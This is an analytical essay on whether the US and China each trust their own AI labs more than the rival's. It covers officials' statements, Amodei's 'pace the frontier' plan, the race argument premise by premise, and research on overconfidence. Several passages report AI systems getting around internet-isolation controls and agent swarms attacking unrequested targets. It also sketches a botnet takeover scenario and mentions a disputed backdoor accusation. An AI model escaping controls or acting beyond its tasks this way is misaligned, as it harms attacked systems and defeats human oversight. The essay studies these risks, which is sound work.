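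In the talks that followed the ceremony, Xi said that the two sides should use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other", according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). This could be an appeal for trust, but it could also be a complaint about American chip controls, which Beijing has long criticised. He proposed that the two sides continue the dialogue, exchange views on risks and benefits, and work together to prevent "misuse and abuse". He named human control as a principle that both should uphold, but the specific danger he suggested fighting together was harm caused by bad users.

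### Accusations and suspicion from the Chinese side

Beijing criticizes American AI more sharply outside ceremonies. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Tsinghua CISS, an international security centre at Tsinghua University, sees this as part of a worrying pattern in which each side answers the other's accusations with its own. The backdoor accusation and the American plan to search Chinese models for backdoors both concern whether a foreign developer might spy on its users, so they are little evidence of which country is more likely to lose control of a system.

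Other Chinese statements express suspicion about why Americans talk about safety. Thorbecke reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account connected to the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's rise. In mid-September the Foreign Ministry objected to the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering". Vance expressed a similar suspicion with his Trojan horse remark, and people in both capitals have responded to warnings about AI by first asking who would benefit from them.

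Someone who thinks this way might believe the danger is small, or might take it seriously and still expect a trap. Either way, the suspicion blocks restraint even if they don't believe their own country's laboratories are more careful.

A few Chinese advisers are much more explicit about the danger on both sides. Xiao Qian, deputy director of the same Tsinghua centre, writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* (2026) that the two countries share a responsibility not to become "joint contributors" to a systemic or even existential risk. Xiao lists loss of control in military uses of AI among the risks on which the two sides largely agree, and points out that a system no longer under control can do harm across borders.

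Xiao also offers a different diagnosis from the objection's, arguing that both countries understand the risks but neither trusts the other to act with "relative restraint and responsibility". Xiao doesn't distinguish doubts about a rival's restraint, which Vance expressed in Rome, from doubts about its care with the technology. Still, the essay suggests that each country's confidence in its own engineers is at most part of what keeps them from cooperating.

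### The argument over Western models

The most direct comparison between the two countries' AI came from Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer. At a summit in Dublin on October 14, 2026, she said that businesses tempted by Chinese models should consider "safety and security elements". She thought they would want to be "on more Western models" for cybersecurity work.

The Chinese state newspaper Global Times replied the next day. Its article *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) quotes an unnamed Chinese expert who said that nobody can judge a model's security by where its developer is based. The expert said that security depends on how a customer installs the model, keeps its data separate and decides who gets access. A second commentator, Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance in Beijing, attributed Friar's remarks to business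 interests. The newspaper also pointed to OpenAI's own incidents, including the one in July in which its models got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet.

The expert has a good point about customers. A bank that runs a Chinese open-weight model on its own offline computers sends no data to China, while a bank that uses an American model over the internet sends its data to someone else's machines. For protecting the bank's records, where the model runs can matter more than where it was made. The two models might still differ in other kinds of safety, such as how easily they can be tricked into harmful behaviour. Neither Friar, as quoted, nor the experts offered test results that would settle the question.

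Both sides also had commercial interests to protect. Chinese open models are cheap and good enough to take business from OpenAI, which hopes that cybersecurity will become an important source of income. Global Times routinely defends Chinese industry. Friar spoke as the finance chief of a private company, so her view can't be taken as the US government's.

On cybersecurity, Friar came close to saying that her own side's AI is safer, whereas the Chinese experts said that a developer's nationality doesn't settle whether its AI is safe. If they are right, China can't claim that its models are safer because they are Chinese either. Only the list of OpenAI's failures hints at a comparison in China's favour, and Global Times didn't state that comparison outright.

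### How much can be inferred from public statements

The table sorts the statements by the four claims that together make up the objection's picture of a confident government.

| Claim | American officials | Chinese officials |
|---|---|---|
| We will keep our AI under control | Trump perhaps implied it; the Action Plan admits that frontier AI is poorly understood | Xi said that both countries are able to |
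| They will not keep theirs under control | Concerned about Chinese power, censorship and backdoors | Concerned about a backdoor and American motives |
| The danger is lower if we build first | Trump, as reporters summarised him | Xi rejected the idea of a contest with a loser |
| Slowing our own developers would not make anyone safer | Vance feared that China would not pause; Jeffries wanted to slow down | Ding wanted working brakes; the Foreign Ministry resisted American calls to slow down |

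Nobody in the table publicly makes all four claims, and nobody in either government clearly supports the second. This counts against the objection. But officials' public statements are a poor guide to their beliefs, and some of the gaps may result from how politicians talk.

Officials who privately doubt their own country's AI laboratories have good reasons to hide it. AI had become an election issue in the United States by September 2026, and admitting doubt could frighten voters and investors. It could also weaken the government's negotiating position abroad. Bessent thinks the American lead brought China into talks, and an official who believes that will want to sound confident before every meeting. Reassuring statements are therefore weak evidence of confidence, because officials with doubts make them too.

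An official's reassurance is weak evidence that the official trusts the country's laboratories, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that an official trusts them. An official who does has a 90% chance of making a reassuring statement and a 10% chance of admitting doubt. For an official who doesn't, the chances are 70% and 30%. A reassurance should then raise the observer's estimate from 50% to about 56%, while an admission should lower it to 25%. The Action Plan's passage about poorly understood systems therefore deserves more weight than Trump's remark in Ireland, although the passage also served a purpose, to introduce a proposal for research.

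American officials' silence about China's ability to control its AI is just as hard to interpret. They may think Chinese laboratories are competent, or they may never have given the matter much thought. But an official who expected a Chinese system to escape would also have a reason to keep quiet. Saying that a Chinese laboratory could lose control of its AI means admitting that AI can escape control, which would lead to questions about OpenAI, so it is safer to warn about Chinese missiles. The belief that one's own country can control AI better than its rival can may therefore be more common in private than in speeches, and the same reasoning applies in Beijing.

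Governments' actions are better evidence than their statements, because acting requires them to give something up. American officials kept two Anthropic models off the market for weeks in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with the president's belief that the feared harms won't happen. But the officials may have been worried about hackers using the models, which would be consistent with trust in Anthropic's control over its models. China has required companies to register and test models for years, but the early tests were about forbidden content, so they too are uncertain evidence of a fear that Chinese systems might escape.

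American officials disagree with one another. Johnson worries about AI running away, while Vance, from the same party, dismisses Skynet. The president's view matters most in a decision to slow down, and Trump has given several versions of his. In China, a small group of leaders who deliberate in secret would make the decision. The Center for American Progress thinks they regard their own laboratories as under control. Xi's speech is compatible with that guess, but also with nearly any other belief about Chinese laboratories, since a visiting head of state might politely keep his views to himself.

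The public evidence about Washington fits other explanations at least as well as it fits confidence in controlling its own AI. American leaders may refuse limits because they doubt that AI can escape control at all, or because they fear losing to China more than they fear an accident. In a negotiation, either motive would lead them to give much the same answer as confidence would.

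## The "better us than them" argument, premise by premise

Developers say outright that their own country's AI projects handle alignment risks more carefully than a rival's, a comparison that officials avoid. On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in favour of slowing AI down. He wrote that projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party "will run the alignment risks that US companies are carefully preventing" (quoted in Bauschard, *The Race to What?*, 2026).

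His sentence belongs to a longer argument that AI companies were using before China was their main worry. In its charter of 2018, OpenAI reasoned that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI if it wanted to influence what AI did to society. Anthropic, in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models, called its own existence a calculated bet: if powerful AI is coming anyway, developers who focus on safety should be at the frontier. Spelled out, the argument runs:

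1. Somebody will build powerful AI, whatever we do.
2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than the others, or we have better values.
4. If we are ahead, we will have time to spare, and we will spend it on safety.
5. So we should build it, and quickly.

Not every developer would accept all of these premises. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei denies that Anthropic's strategy means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". He wants to set an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, which he calls a "Race to the Top". But he says the example is more influential when the leading company sets it, and he admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

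The identity of "them" has changed. OpenAI's founders worried about Google. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, and Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, later started xAI. Each new company presented itself as a safer developer, and each added another competitor. This shows how easily a rival can adopt the same argument, though it doesn't prove that any of these companies was wrong about its own care.

### Somebody will build it anyway

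Amodei defended this premise well in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He thought the recipe for powerful AI was so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He predicted that authoritarian countries would carry on even if every company in the democracies stopped. He saw no way to persuade them to stop, because the technology is worth so much to their economies and armies and nobody could enforce a ban.

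The argument depends on powerful AI arriving at about the same time whether or not "we" build it. If abstaining delayed it by ten years, safety researchers would have ten more years to work, and it would hardly matter that someone eventually built it. China's lag of several months doesn't show that it would get there only a few months later if the Americans stopped, because it would no longer have new American advances to copy.

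In September, American security agencies accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). People's Daily's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called the charge groundless, but also described distillation as a common way for AI models to learn from one another. If the accusation is right and Chinese companies get much of their progress from distilling American models, they would slow down when the Americans did, which is evidence against the premise.

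Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, goes further, arguing that nothing about the future of AI is inevitable because regulation rewards some uses of a technology and punishes others. This doesn't fully answer the worry about China, since American regulators have no authority over a laboratory in Hangzhou. But Washington has some influence over how many chips that laboratory can buy. Anyone who expects export controls to delay China for years can't also treat the date of China's arrival as fixed.

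### Being first decides a great deal

Supporters of the argument usually give a military reason. Amodei argues that even if Chinese projects avoided losing control of their AI, they could use it to dominate the democracies, for example with AI-driven drones. He also reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. A developer that reaches this stage a few months early might therefore pull away from everyone else.

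Stefan Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he asks what exactly a country is leading in. One country might have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI running in more factories, and a model that tops the rankings in September may lose its place in October. A high score also doesn't supply the minerals, parts, trained engineers and transport needed to get drones to a war. Bauschard argues that the important questions are whether one side can do something specific that the other can't stop, such as disabling the other's weapons through a cyberattack, and how long that advantage would last.

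He also accuses Amodei of a contradiction. Amodei warns that AI could escape human control, but when he discusses China he treats the same systems as obedient tools of the state. This is a little unfair, because Amodei's sentence covers both cases: either the Chinese projects have an accident, or they avoid one and become dangerous in another way. But the sentence doesn't mention that the United States faces the same two possibilities. If nobody can control the first superintelligence, it makes no difference which country builds it.

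### We are more careful

This premise makes sense only if the danger depends on how developers behave. Amodei thinks it does, and in Part 2 he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds. In his view, whether a developer loses control of a model depends on how carefully it trains the model, how well it can see what is going on inside it, and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong. If he is right, it is reasonable to prefer developers who do these things well.

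Anthropic has also taken some action. In September it committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access inside the company, without waiting for its competitors to do the same, and the arrangement had begun by November. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)*, calls this the first time a laboratory has unilaterally bound itself to such measures, though he finds them modest.

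None of this shows that American companies are more careful than Chinese ones. Anthropic published an essay in May 2026 that offered evidence about Chinese safety practices. According to a summary on the blog gu-log (2026), the company was worried that models would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Weak safeguards against such misuse are at most indirect evidence about loss of control.

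The better party also has to be careful enough, not just more careful than a bad competitor. Amodei's own essay gives reason to doubt that it is. He describes a swarm of OpenAI's agents launching cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack, and adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. These incidents are hard to reconcile with the idea that American companies are "carefully preventing" the same risks, unless "preventing" means trying to prevent.

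Another problem is that developers judge for themselves who should win. OpenAI promised in its charter that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing and help. OpenAI's leaders would have to decide that a rival deserved to win before they could keep that promise. Developers who doubt that they are careful enough may drop out or slow down, which would leave the most optimistic in the lead. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race whose speed it proposes to regulate, and he doubts that the industry should police itself, whatever Amodei's motives are.

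### We have better values

Amodei fears China partly because of what its government would do with AI that worked perfectly. In January remarks reported in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he calls China an autocracy with a high-tech surveillance state and says that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me". This is the best reason to care about the builder's values, because if an AI system reliably obeys its owner, the owner's wishes decide what happens to everyone else.

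A government's values matter only once it can control its AI. A democracy and a dictatorship that train the same model by the same method run the same risk that it will disobey them. Having better values is also different from being better at controlling AI, since a brutal government can have better engineers than a decent one. People often confuse the two claims because both make "us" sound like the responsible party.

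Someone who cares only about whose values prevail should still worry about speed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country counts the future as good only if it wins the race and keeps control of its AI. Racing hard gives it an 80% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 50% chance of keeping control, so the chance of a good future is 40%. Taking more care lowers the chance of winning to 60% but raises the chance of keeping control to 70%, which makes the chance of a good future slightly higher, at 42%.

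It is also unclear whose values would prevail. Amodei ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, though he admitted this was awkward for the head of one to say. These companies own the data centres, know best how to use the models, and may be able to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users. An American victory might give the power to an elected government or to an unelected company, and the premise is much less attractive in the second case.

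### A lead buys time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of this claim in *Situational Awareness*, a long 2024 essay. He expected AI to start automating AI research, after which systems might improve faster than anyone could learn to control them. A developer with a two-year lead could then spend some months on alignment and still finish first, but one only two months ahead would have no time to pause. Anthropic's May 2026 essay made the related point that if the two countries' laboratories are nearly level, both will release models sooner and test them less, and governments will hesitate to impose stricter rules.

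This premise has considerable merit, because a developer with a competitor close behind loses more with each month of caution. But a lead can be used only once, and the current US lead is small. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk. If the lead is about seven months, using all of it would provide between 30% and 60% of that time and leave the United States with no lead.

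Whoever holds the lead may not be willing to use it up by waiting. A company that waits loses customers to competitors that don't, and a government that waits gives up the military advantage it wanted from the lead. The people who have argued most strongly that a Chinese lead would be a disaster will probably find it hardest to watch the American lead shrink from six months to two. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or a substantial part of its commercial lead for its mission, which is some evidence that a developer can give up a lead. But Anthropic lost that ground to other American companies, not to China, which is the rival the argument is about.

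Some safety measures barely reduce the lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the safety rules then under discussion, such as testing and disclosure, would add about 1% to the cost of training a model. That would reduce America's advantage in computing power from roughly ten to one to about 9.9 to one. He thought the effect was so small that even its direction was uncertain, since some of what safety advocates want, such as better protection against theft, would help America in the race.

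If Alexander is right, a country doesn't need to hurry to make room for ordinary precautions. But his estimate doesn't cover a deliberate slowdown. Waiting six months for alignment research to catch up would delay the country by six months, however cheap the tests are.

### Why hurry?

Someone could accept the first four premises without accepting "quickly". Suppose that China will build a dangerous system in 2032 whatever happens, and that the United States is on course to do so in 2031. If the United States hurried, it could finish in 2030 and double its lead from one year to two. Researchers would still have until 2032 to solve alignment before a Chinese system appeared, but they would have a year less before an American one did. If China instead sped up in response and finished in the middle of 2031, they would also have half a year less before the Chinese system.

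Hurrying would give the Americans two years instead of one to study a nearly dangerous system. Amodei thinks such study is very valuable. He writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because alignment work on those early models felt like doing psychology experiments on bacteria, whereas researchers can learn a great deal from today's models. But if today's models are good enough to learn from, the value of studying them is a reason to stop and do that, and no longer a reason to rush to build the next ones.

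Katzke and Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that racing to build superintelligence defeats its own purpose. They accept the racers' premise that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. The more firmly someone believes this, the more dangerous the race should look. A rival that saw itself losing would have every reason to attack or sabotage the leader before it finished. Both sides would cut back on safety to go faster, making loss of control more likely. The winner would hold enough power to threaten democracy at home.

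According to one analysis, the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. Each would prefer that both hold back, and races only because it doubts the other will. Better monitoring could solve that problem, but it would not be enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side would race even if it knew the other was holding back.

The part of this argument about losing control will not persuade a confident government, because such a government thinks its own laboratories can go fast safely. But the danger of war still gives it a reason to avoid a race, since that danger depends on what Beijing fears and not on how good American engineers are. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report which warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort.

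### Chinese versions of the argument

Chinese developers also have a motive to race, but it may be a different one. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that Chinese AI could not remain a follower forever, which is an argument about originality and national standing. Leading figures from Zhipu, Moonshot, Alibaba and Tencent met at a summit in Beijing in January 2026. Their topics included competition with the United States, open and closed models, and business, according to ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. Whether any of them believes that China would build powerful AI more safely than America is an open question.

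The nearest Chinese equivalent comes from state media. In August, Yuyuan Tantian, an account connected to China's state broadcaster, wrote that American frontier models had "already developed in a distorted direction" and that Washington had repeatedly retreated from guarding safety boundaries, according to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*. The account describes a careless rival but doesn't conclude that China should therefore finish first. A country that is behind can't easily use the rest of the argument, because it has no lead to use for safety work.

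### Amodei's plan for slowing down

Amodei's September essay seems at first to reject all this. He writes that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on the risks can keep up. He changed his mind because of the acceleration since the summer and the OpenAI incident. He fears that a swarm of agents as misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over the entire internet within six to 12 months by building a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

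The plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access to its work. They check that it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help to assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without the government's help.
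3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as they can, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

In this plan, slowing down means that companies keep training models but take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders confirm that they have. Amodei expects that progress will still feel fast.

Bauschard reports Amodei's view that the democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over Chinese projects, because otherwise those projects could pull ahead. Amodei therefore wants to increase that lead. He asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to crack down on smuggling, distillation, and Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He believes these measures together would widen America's lead significantly over the next three to five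 years, when he expects AI to matter most to the balance of power. The passage appears in Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026).

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that Anthropic already wanted tighter export controls because its Chinese rivals were closing the gap. The plan to use the lead to go slower was new in September.

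### The replies

Other developers welcomed the essay within hours. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that he agreed about the need to pace the frontier and that his company had been discussing it for weeks (Gupta, 2026, *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*). Musk also agreed. The White House was less receptive. Trump played down the need for a slowdown, and David Sacks replied that the companies were free to slow down by themselves.

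Sacks had a point about the first step, which Anthropic took alone. The second step is harder for companies to take without the government, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may break competition law. No American company can take the third step.

China's foreign ministry responded to the essay on September 14, when its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that all parties should work together and that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the governance of AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, attributes a sharper reply, about America's pursuit of "technological hegemony", to the commerce ministry. But that ministry was responding to the accusations about distillation on September 9, three days before the essay appeared.

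Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and quoted several Chinese experts who criticised it. One of them, the policy commentator Xiang Ligang, said Amodei contradicts himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to hold China back. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, thought AI companies gain from making their products sound dangerous, because a company seen as deciding the fate of nations is worth more than an ordinary one. He still wanted people to take the long-term risks seriously.

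Xiang's charge is only partly right. A country can consistently restrict a rival and negotiate with it, as the superpowers did throughout the Cold War. In practice, though, China has to want the deal. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted by ABC News, asks what cooperation on safety would look like from Beijing if Washington also cut off China's access to the most advanced computing. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a slowdown that keeps it permanently in second place. He would use the threat of restrictions to get both countries to slow down. Amodei wants the restrictions to stay ahead, and it is hard to see what he would offer Beijing in return for signing.

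### Whether Amodei has given the argument up

Puel describes the essay as a reversal, and it does reverse Amodei's position on one point, whether AI can be slowed. In January he had called the idea of stopping, or even substantially slowing, AI fundamentally untenable. By September he thought the democracies could slow down and had to, because he no longer trusted American companies, including his own, to keep control at their current speed.

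He keeps the rest of the argument. In November he wrote that a pause would be "both infeasible and undesirable" and that authoritarian states must not build AI first. He still believes that it matters who leads, that American companies are the more careful ones, and that a lead provides time for safety. He takes this last premise more seriously than most people who rely on it, because he proposes to start using up the lead now, before anyone has won. Aschenbrenner left that for later, when the pressure to keep going would be at its worst.

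So Amodei has dropped "quickly" and restated most of what came before it. In the terms used earlier, his absolute confidence has fallen while his comparative confidence has stayed high. He still wants a slowdown and accepts that a global one would need China's help, but this combination means he would slow down without China only as far as the American lead allows. If the Chinese companies caught up next spring, then by his reasoning the Americans could not slow down alone, however badly their own systems were behaving.

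## Why each side may be overconfident

Amodei has lost one kind of confidence and kept the other. Both kinds can be mistaken, but in different ways. Moore and Healy (2008), in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, distinguish three errors that often go by the same name:

- Overestimation is thinking that one's own performance or chance of success is higher than it is. A laboratory that puts its risk of losing control at 5% when the true figure is 30% overestimates itself.
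- Overplacement is wrongly thinking that one is better than others. A laboratory that thinks it is safer than its rival when the two are equally safe overplaces itself.
- Overprecision is being more certain of one's estimate than the evidence allows. A laboratory might say that its risk is between 4% and 6% when its tests can't rule out 40%.

A state that is confident it can control its own AI may be overestimating its ability, and one that is confident it can do so better than its rival may be overplacing itself. Either may also be overprecise, meaning too certain that its judgment is correct, as can a state that is pessimistic about controlling its AI.

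### Drivers, war games and officials

The best-known evidence of overplacement comes from drivers. In 1981 Ola Svenson had 81 people in the United States and 80 in Sweden compare their own driving with that of the other participants. Among the Americans, 88% ranked themselves above average for safety and 93% for skill. The Swedish figures were 77% and 69%. *We are all less risky and more skillful than our fellow drivers* (Koppel, Andersson and colleagues, 2023) repeated the survey with 1,203 Americans. On a close copy of Svenson's scale, more than 90% put themselves in the better half of drivers in their state for both safety and skill. When the researchers added an option for exactly average, the figure for skill fell to 78%.

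Some of this pride may be accurate. A few drivers have most of the accidents, so a large majority can have fewer than the mean. *Can it be true that most drivers are safer than the average driver?* examines data in which between 70% and 90% of drivers had fewer accidents than the mean. This can't explain the answers to Koppel and colleagues' main question, which was about rank, because only half of all drivers can be in the better half. But if serious AI accidents are rare, nearly every laboratory can likewise truthfully say that it has had fewer than the mean.

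In *Overconfidence in Wargames* (2006), the political scientist Dominic Johnson and colleagues looked for overconfidence in a setting closer to international politics. Players who were more overconfident about their own chances were also more likely to attack. This doesn't show that confidence made them attack, since aggressive people may simply be more confident.

In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) asked 1,894 officials, both military officers and civilians, from more than 40 NATO members and partner countries to judge how likely various statements about world affairs were to be true. Statements they thought 90% likely were true only 57% of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong in more than a quarter of cases. Almost all of them (96%) would have scored better if they had been less sure of every answer.

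Friedman also asked some officials how likely it was that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked others the reverse. The average answers to two such questions should add up to 100%, but across 280 pairs they came to 110%. Officials tend to overestimate the likelihood of whichever statement they are asked about. If an American president asks how likely it is that American laboratories are more careful than Chinese ones, the advisers' estimate will probably be slightly too high. Xi's advisers could make the same mistake about Chinese laboratories, even if neither group felt any national pride.

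### Hard tasks make people modest

Moore and Healy's experiment gives a reason to doubt that each country naturally thinks its own engineers are the best. They had 82 students take 18 ten-question quizzes, some easy and some very hard, and guess their own score and that of a randomly chosen earlier participant.

| | Easy quizzes | Hard quizzes |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 8.86 | 0.71 |
| Score students thought they had | 8.64 | 1.50 |
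| Error about their own score | 0.22 too low | 0.79 too high |
| Error about their lead over the other person | 0.48 too high | 1.36 too low |

After a hard quiz, students overestimated their own scores but thought they had done worse than other people. After an easy one, they underestimated their scores but thought they had done better than others. Only overprecision, which is being too sure that one's estimates are accurate, appeared at every level of difficulty. When students gave ranges they were about 90% sure contained the true score, the ranges contained it 73% of the time.

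Moore and Healy explain the pattern by what people know. A student has a fair idea of how a quiz went but hardly any idea of how someone else did, so the guess about the other person stays closer to what the student expected beforehand. In their model, the guess about someone else is an average of two numbers:

expected score of the other = b × score expected beforehand + (1 − b) × own score

The weight b is between 0 and 1, and is larger when people's abilities differ more. As an invented example, suppose b is one half and a laboratory expects any competent developer to pass five of ten tests of control. If it passes only one, it will guess that its rival passed three, and if it passes nine, it will guess seven. So it will think it did worse than its rival after a hard test and better after an easy one.

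Alignment is much more like the hard quizzes than the easy ones. A government that knew its own laboratories were doing badly might therefore still overestimate their control, while suspecting that the rival's control was better.

### What could make each side feel superior anyway

Alignment may not seem hard to decision-makers. A minister who uses a chatbot every day sees it follow instructions hundreds of times and may never see it misbehave. A researcher who spends the week trying to make the same model misbehave gets a very different impression. Moore and Healy point out that beginning drivers think they are worse than average, while experienced drivers think they are better. If controlling today's models seems routine, officials may feel more capable than their rivals for the same reason that students felt superior after an easy quiz, even though controlling much more capable systems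 could be far harder.

The effect also depends on whether people see losing control as failing a difficult test or as suffering a rare misfortune. Avoiding a rare misfortune is an easy task in Moore and Healy's sense, because most people succeed. They cite a study of Chinese respondents during the SARS epidemic, who overestimated their chance of catching the disease but still thought they were at less risk than their peers. Americans made the same two errors about terrorist attacks. Officials who see losing control of an AI as a rare misfortune could be quite frightened of it and still expect it to happen to the other country first.

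Poor information about the rival can make a side underconfident as well as overconfident. In Moore and Healy's model, people who know little about others fall back on their prior expectations, so they rate themselves higher relative to others after an easy task and lower after a hard one. If American officials already expect Chinese companies to cut corners, a shortage of evidence will preserve that expectation, but it would equally preserve an exaggerated respect for Chinese engineering.

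National pride can supply the unfavourable expectation. The simplest version of the model assumes that people start out thinking they are no better than anyone else, and the students did predict the same score for themselves and others before each quiz. Citizens of a great power may start out thinking their country is better. They also hear far more about it. The psychologist Klaus Fiedler argued that when news about two groups is mostly good, people end up preferring the group they hear more about. Moore and Healy, who build on his work, add that the news must be better than people expected. An American who reads about a new American safety method every week, and almost never about a Chinese one, could come to prefer American laboratories without any hostility to China. This explanation is plausible, but the quizzes didn't test it, because the students competed as individuals.

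Commercial interest probably matters too. Moore and Healy paid the students up to $2 for each set of accurate predictions, which gave them a reason to report what they believed. The head of an AI company that sells to banks and hospitals gains much more by sounding certain than by giving a well-calibrated estimate, and may come to believe the company's models are safe after saying so for years. But the company's engineers could know better, so a sales pitch is poor evidence of what the company believes.

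### The illusion of control

The illusion of control, another well-known idea, seems to fit this subject well. The psychologist Ellen Langer argued in 1975 that people behave as if they could control events that depend entirely on chance. *Langer's Illusion of Control and the Cognitive Model of Disordered Gambling* (Clark and Wohl, 2021) describes her most famous experiment, in which office workers bought $1 lottery tickets that were cards with pictures of football players. Langer let 27 people choose their card and assigned cards to another 26. Shortly before the draw, she asked how much they would sell their ticket back for. Those who had chosen their card wanted $8.67 on average, and the others wanted $1.96.

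The result has not held up well. According to the blog post *The illusion of the illusion of control* (2015), four attempts in 1995 to replicate this and related work all failed. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021), in *Does Choice Cause an Illusion of Control?*, ran 17 experiments with 10,825 people and found that choosing rarely made anyone feel more likely to win. When it seemed to, it was because some people already believed one option was luckier and chose it. They also suggest that Langer's office workers may just have liked the player on their card, or feared they would regret selling a winning ticket. Monson, James and colleagues (2024), in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition?*, hid a prize in one of three boxes and asked 3,064 people for the odds. About 22% wrongly gave the boxes unequal odds, whether or not they had chosen their own box.

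It would be a mistake to argue that developers trust their AI merely because they built it. Langer's related finding, that people who win early in a game of pure chance think they are good at it, has held up better in replications. FORRT's *Heads I win, tails it's chance*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, lists a successful online replication, though the effect was smaller than the replicators expected. A laboratory whose first few models behaved well might similarly conclude that it is good at controlling AI. Its record would be better evidence of skill than a gambler's, because training does affect how a model behaves, but it would mainly be evidence about similar models.

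### Blaming the rival's character

People also judge other people's failures more harshly than their own. When a basketball player misses a free throw, the cause could be clumsiness or poor lighting. Gilbert and Malone's *Correspondence bias* describes a tendency to blame the player too readily. Friedman cites the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts take full credit for their judgements that turn out well and explain away the ones that don't.

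The political scientist Robert Jervis applied this kind of reasoning to states in *War and Misperception* (1988). He observes that when another country does something unexpected and unwelcome, leaders usually conclude that they misread its motives and seldom consider that they may have misread its situation. He suspects that mistakes about the situation may be more common.

Suppose an agent built by a Chinese company breaks into a hospital's computers, and a week later an American agent does the same. An official in Washington might blame the Chinese accident on a political system in which nobody dares to report bad news, and the American one on a faulty setting that engineers have since corrected. An official in Beijing might blame the American accident on greed and the Chinese one on a new tool that needed adjusting. Both officials could then remain confident that their own country controls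 AI better, and each would have a further reason to distrust the other side.

Jervis's *Hypotheses on Misperception* describes a case from the 1880s, when Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their representatives on the islands kept provoking each other. Each government assumed that its own representatives were following instructions and that whatever the other side's representatives did was official policy. Each therefore overestimated its control over its own people and blamed the other government for acts that nobody in the other capital had ordered. Two governments could easily repeat this mistake with AI agents that break into foreign computers on their own initiative.

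The Samoan mistake is not quite the belief that the objection describes, because each government trusted its own control but also overestimated its rival's. A summary of Jervis's article, *Hypotheses on misperception*, lists a general tendency for states to see others as more hostile, centralised and coordinated than they are. An American official with these biases would expect Chinese AI to be obedient and dangerous. Officials in Washington say something close to this, and it gives them little reason to fear a Chinese accident.

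It is also hard to prove that a particular government is biased. Jervis notes that a leader who thought an event was 90% likely may have judged the odds correctly even if it didn't happen. Chinese and American institutions do differ, and an official who blames an accident on a country's institutions may sometimes be right.

### Why the most optimistic developer goes first

The explanations so far depend on someone reasoning badly. Overconfidence can also arise in a group of unbiased developers, because those who doubt that their own AI is safe hold back, while those who are confident go ahead.

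Economists call a version of this problem in auctions the winner's curse. Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, and each makes an honest estimate of the field's value. Some estimates are too high and others too low, and the company with the highest one wins. Even if the average estimate is correct, the winner will probably have paid too much.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) extends the winner's curse to decisions that affect everyone. Suppose any one of several people could release a risky discovery, and all of them want what is best for the world. If the release would do harm, most will see that and refrain. But the more people there are, the more likely it is that at least one will misjudge the danger badly enough to go ahead.

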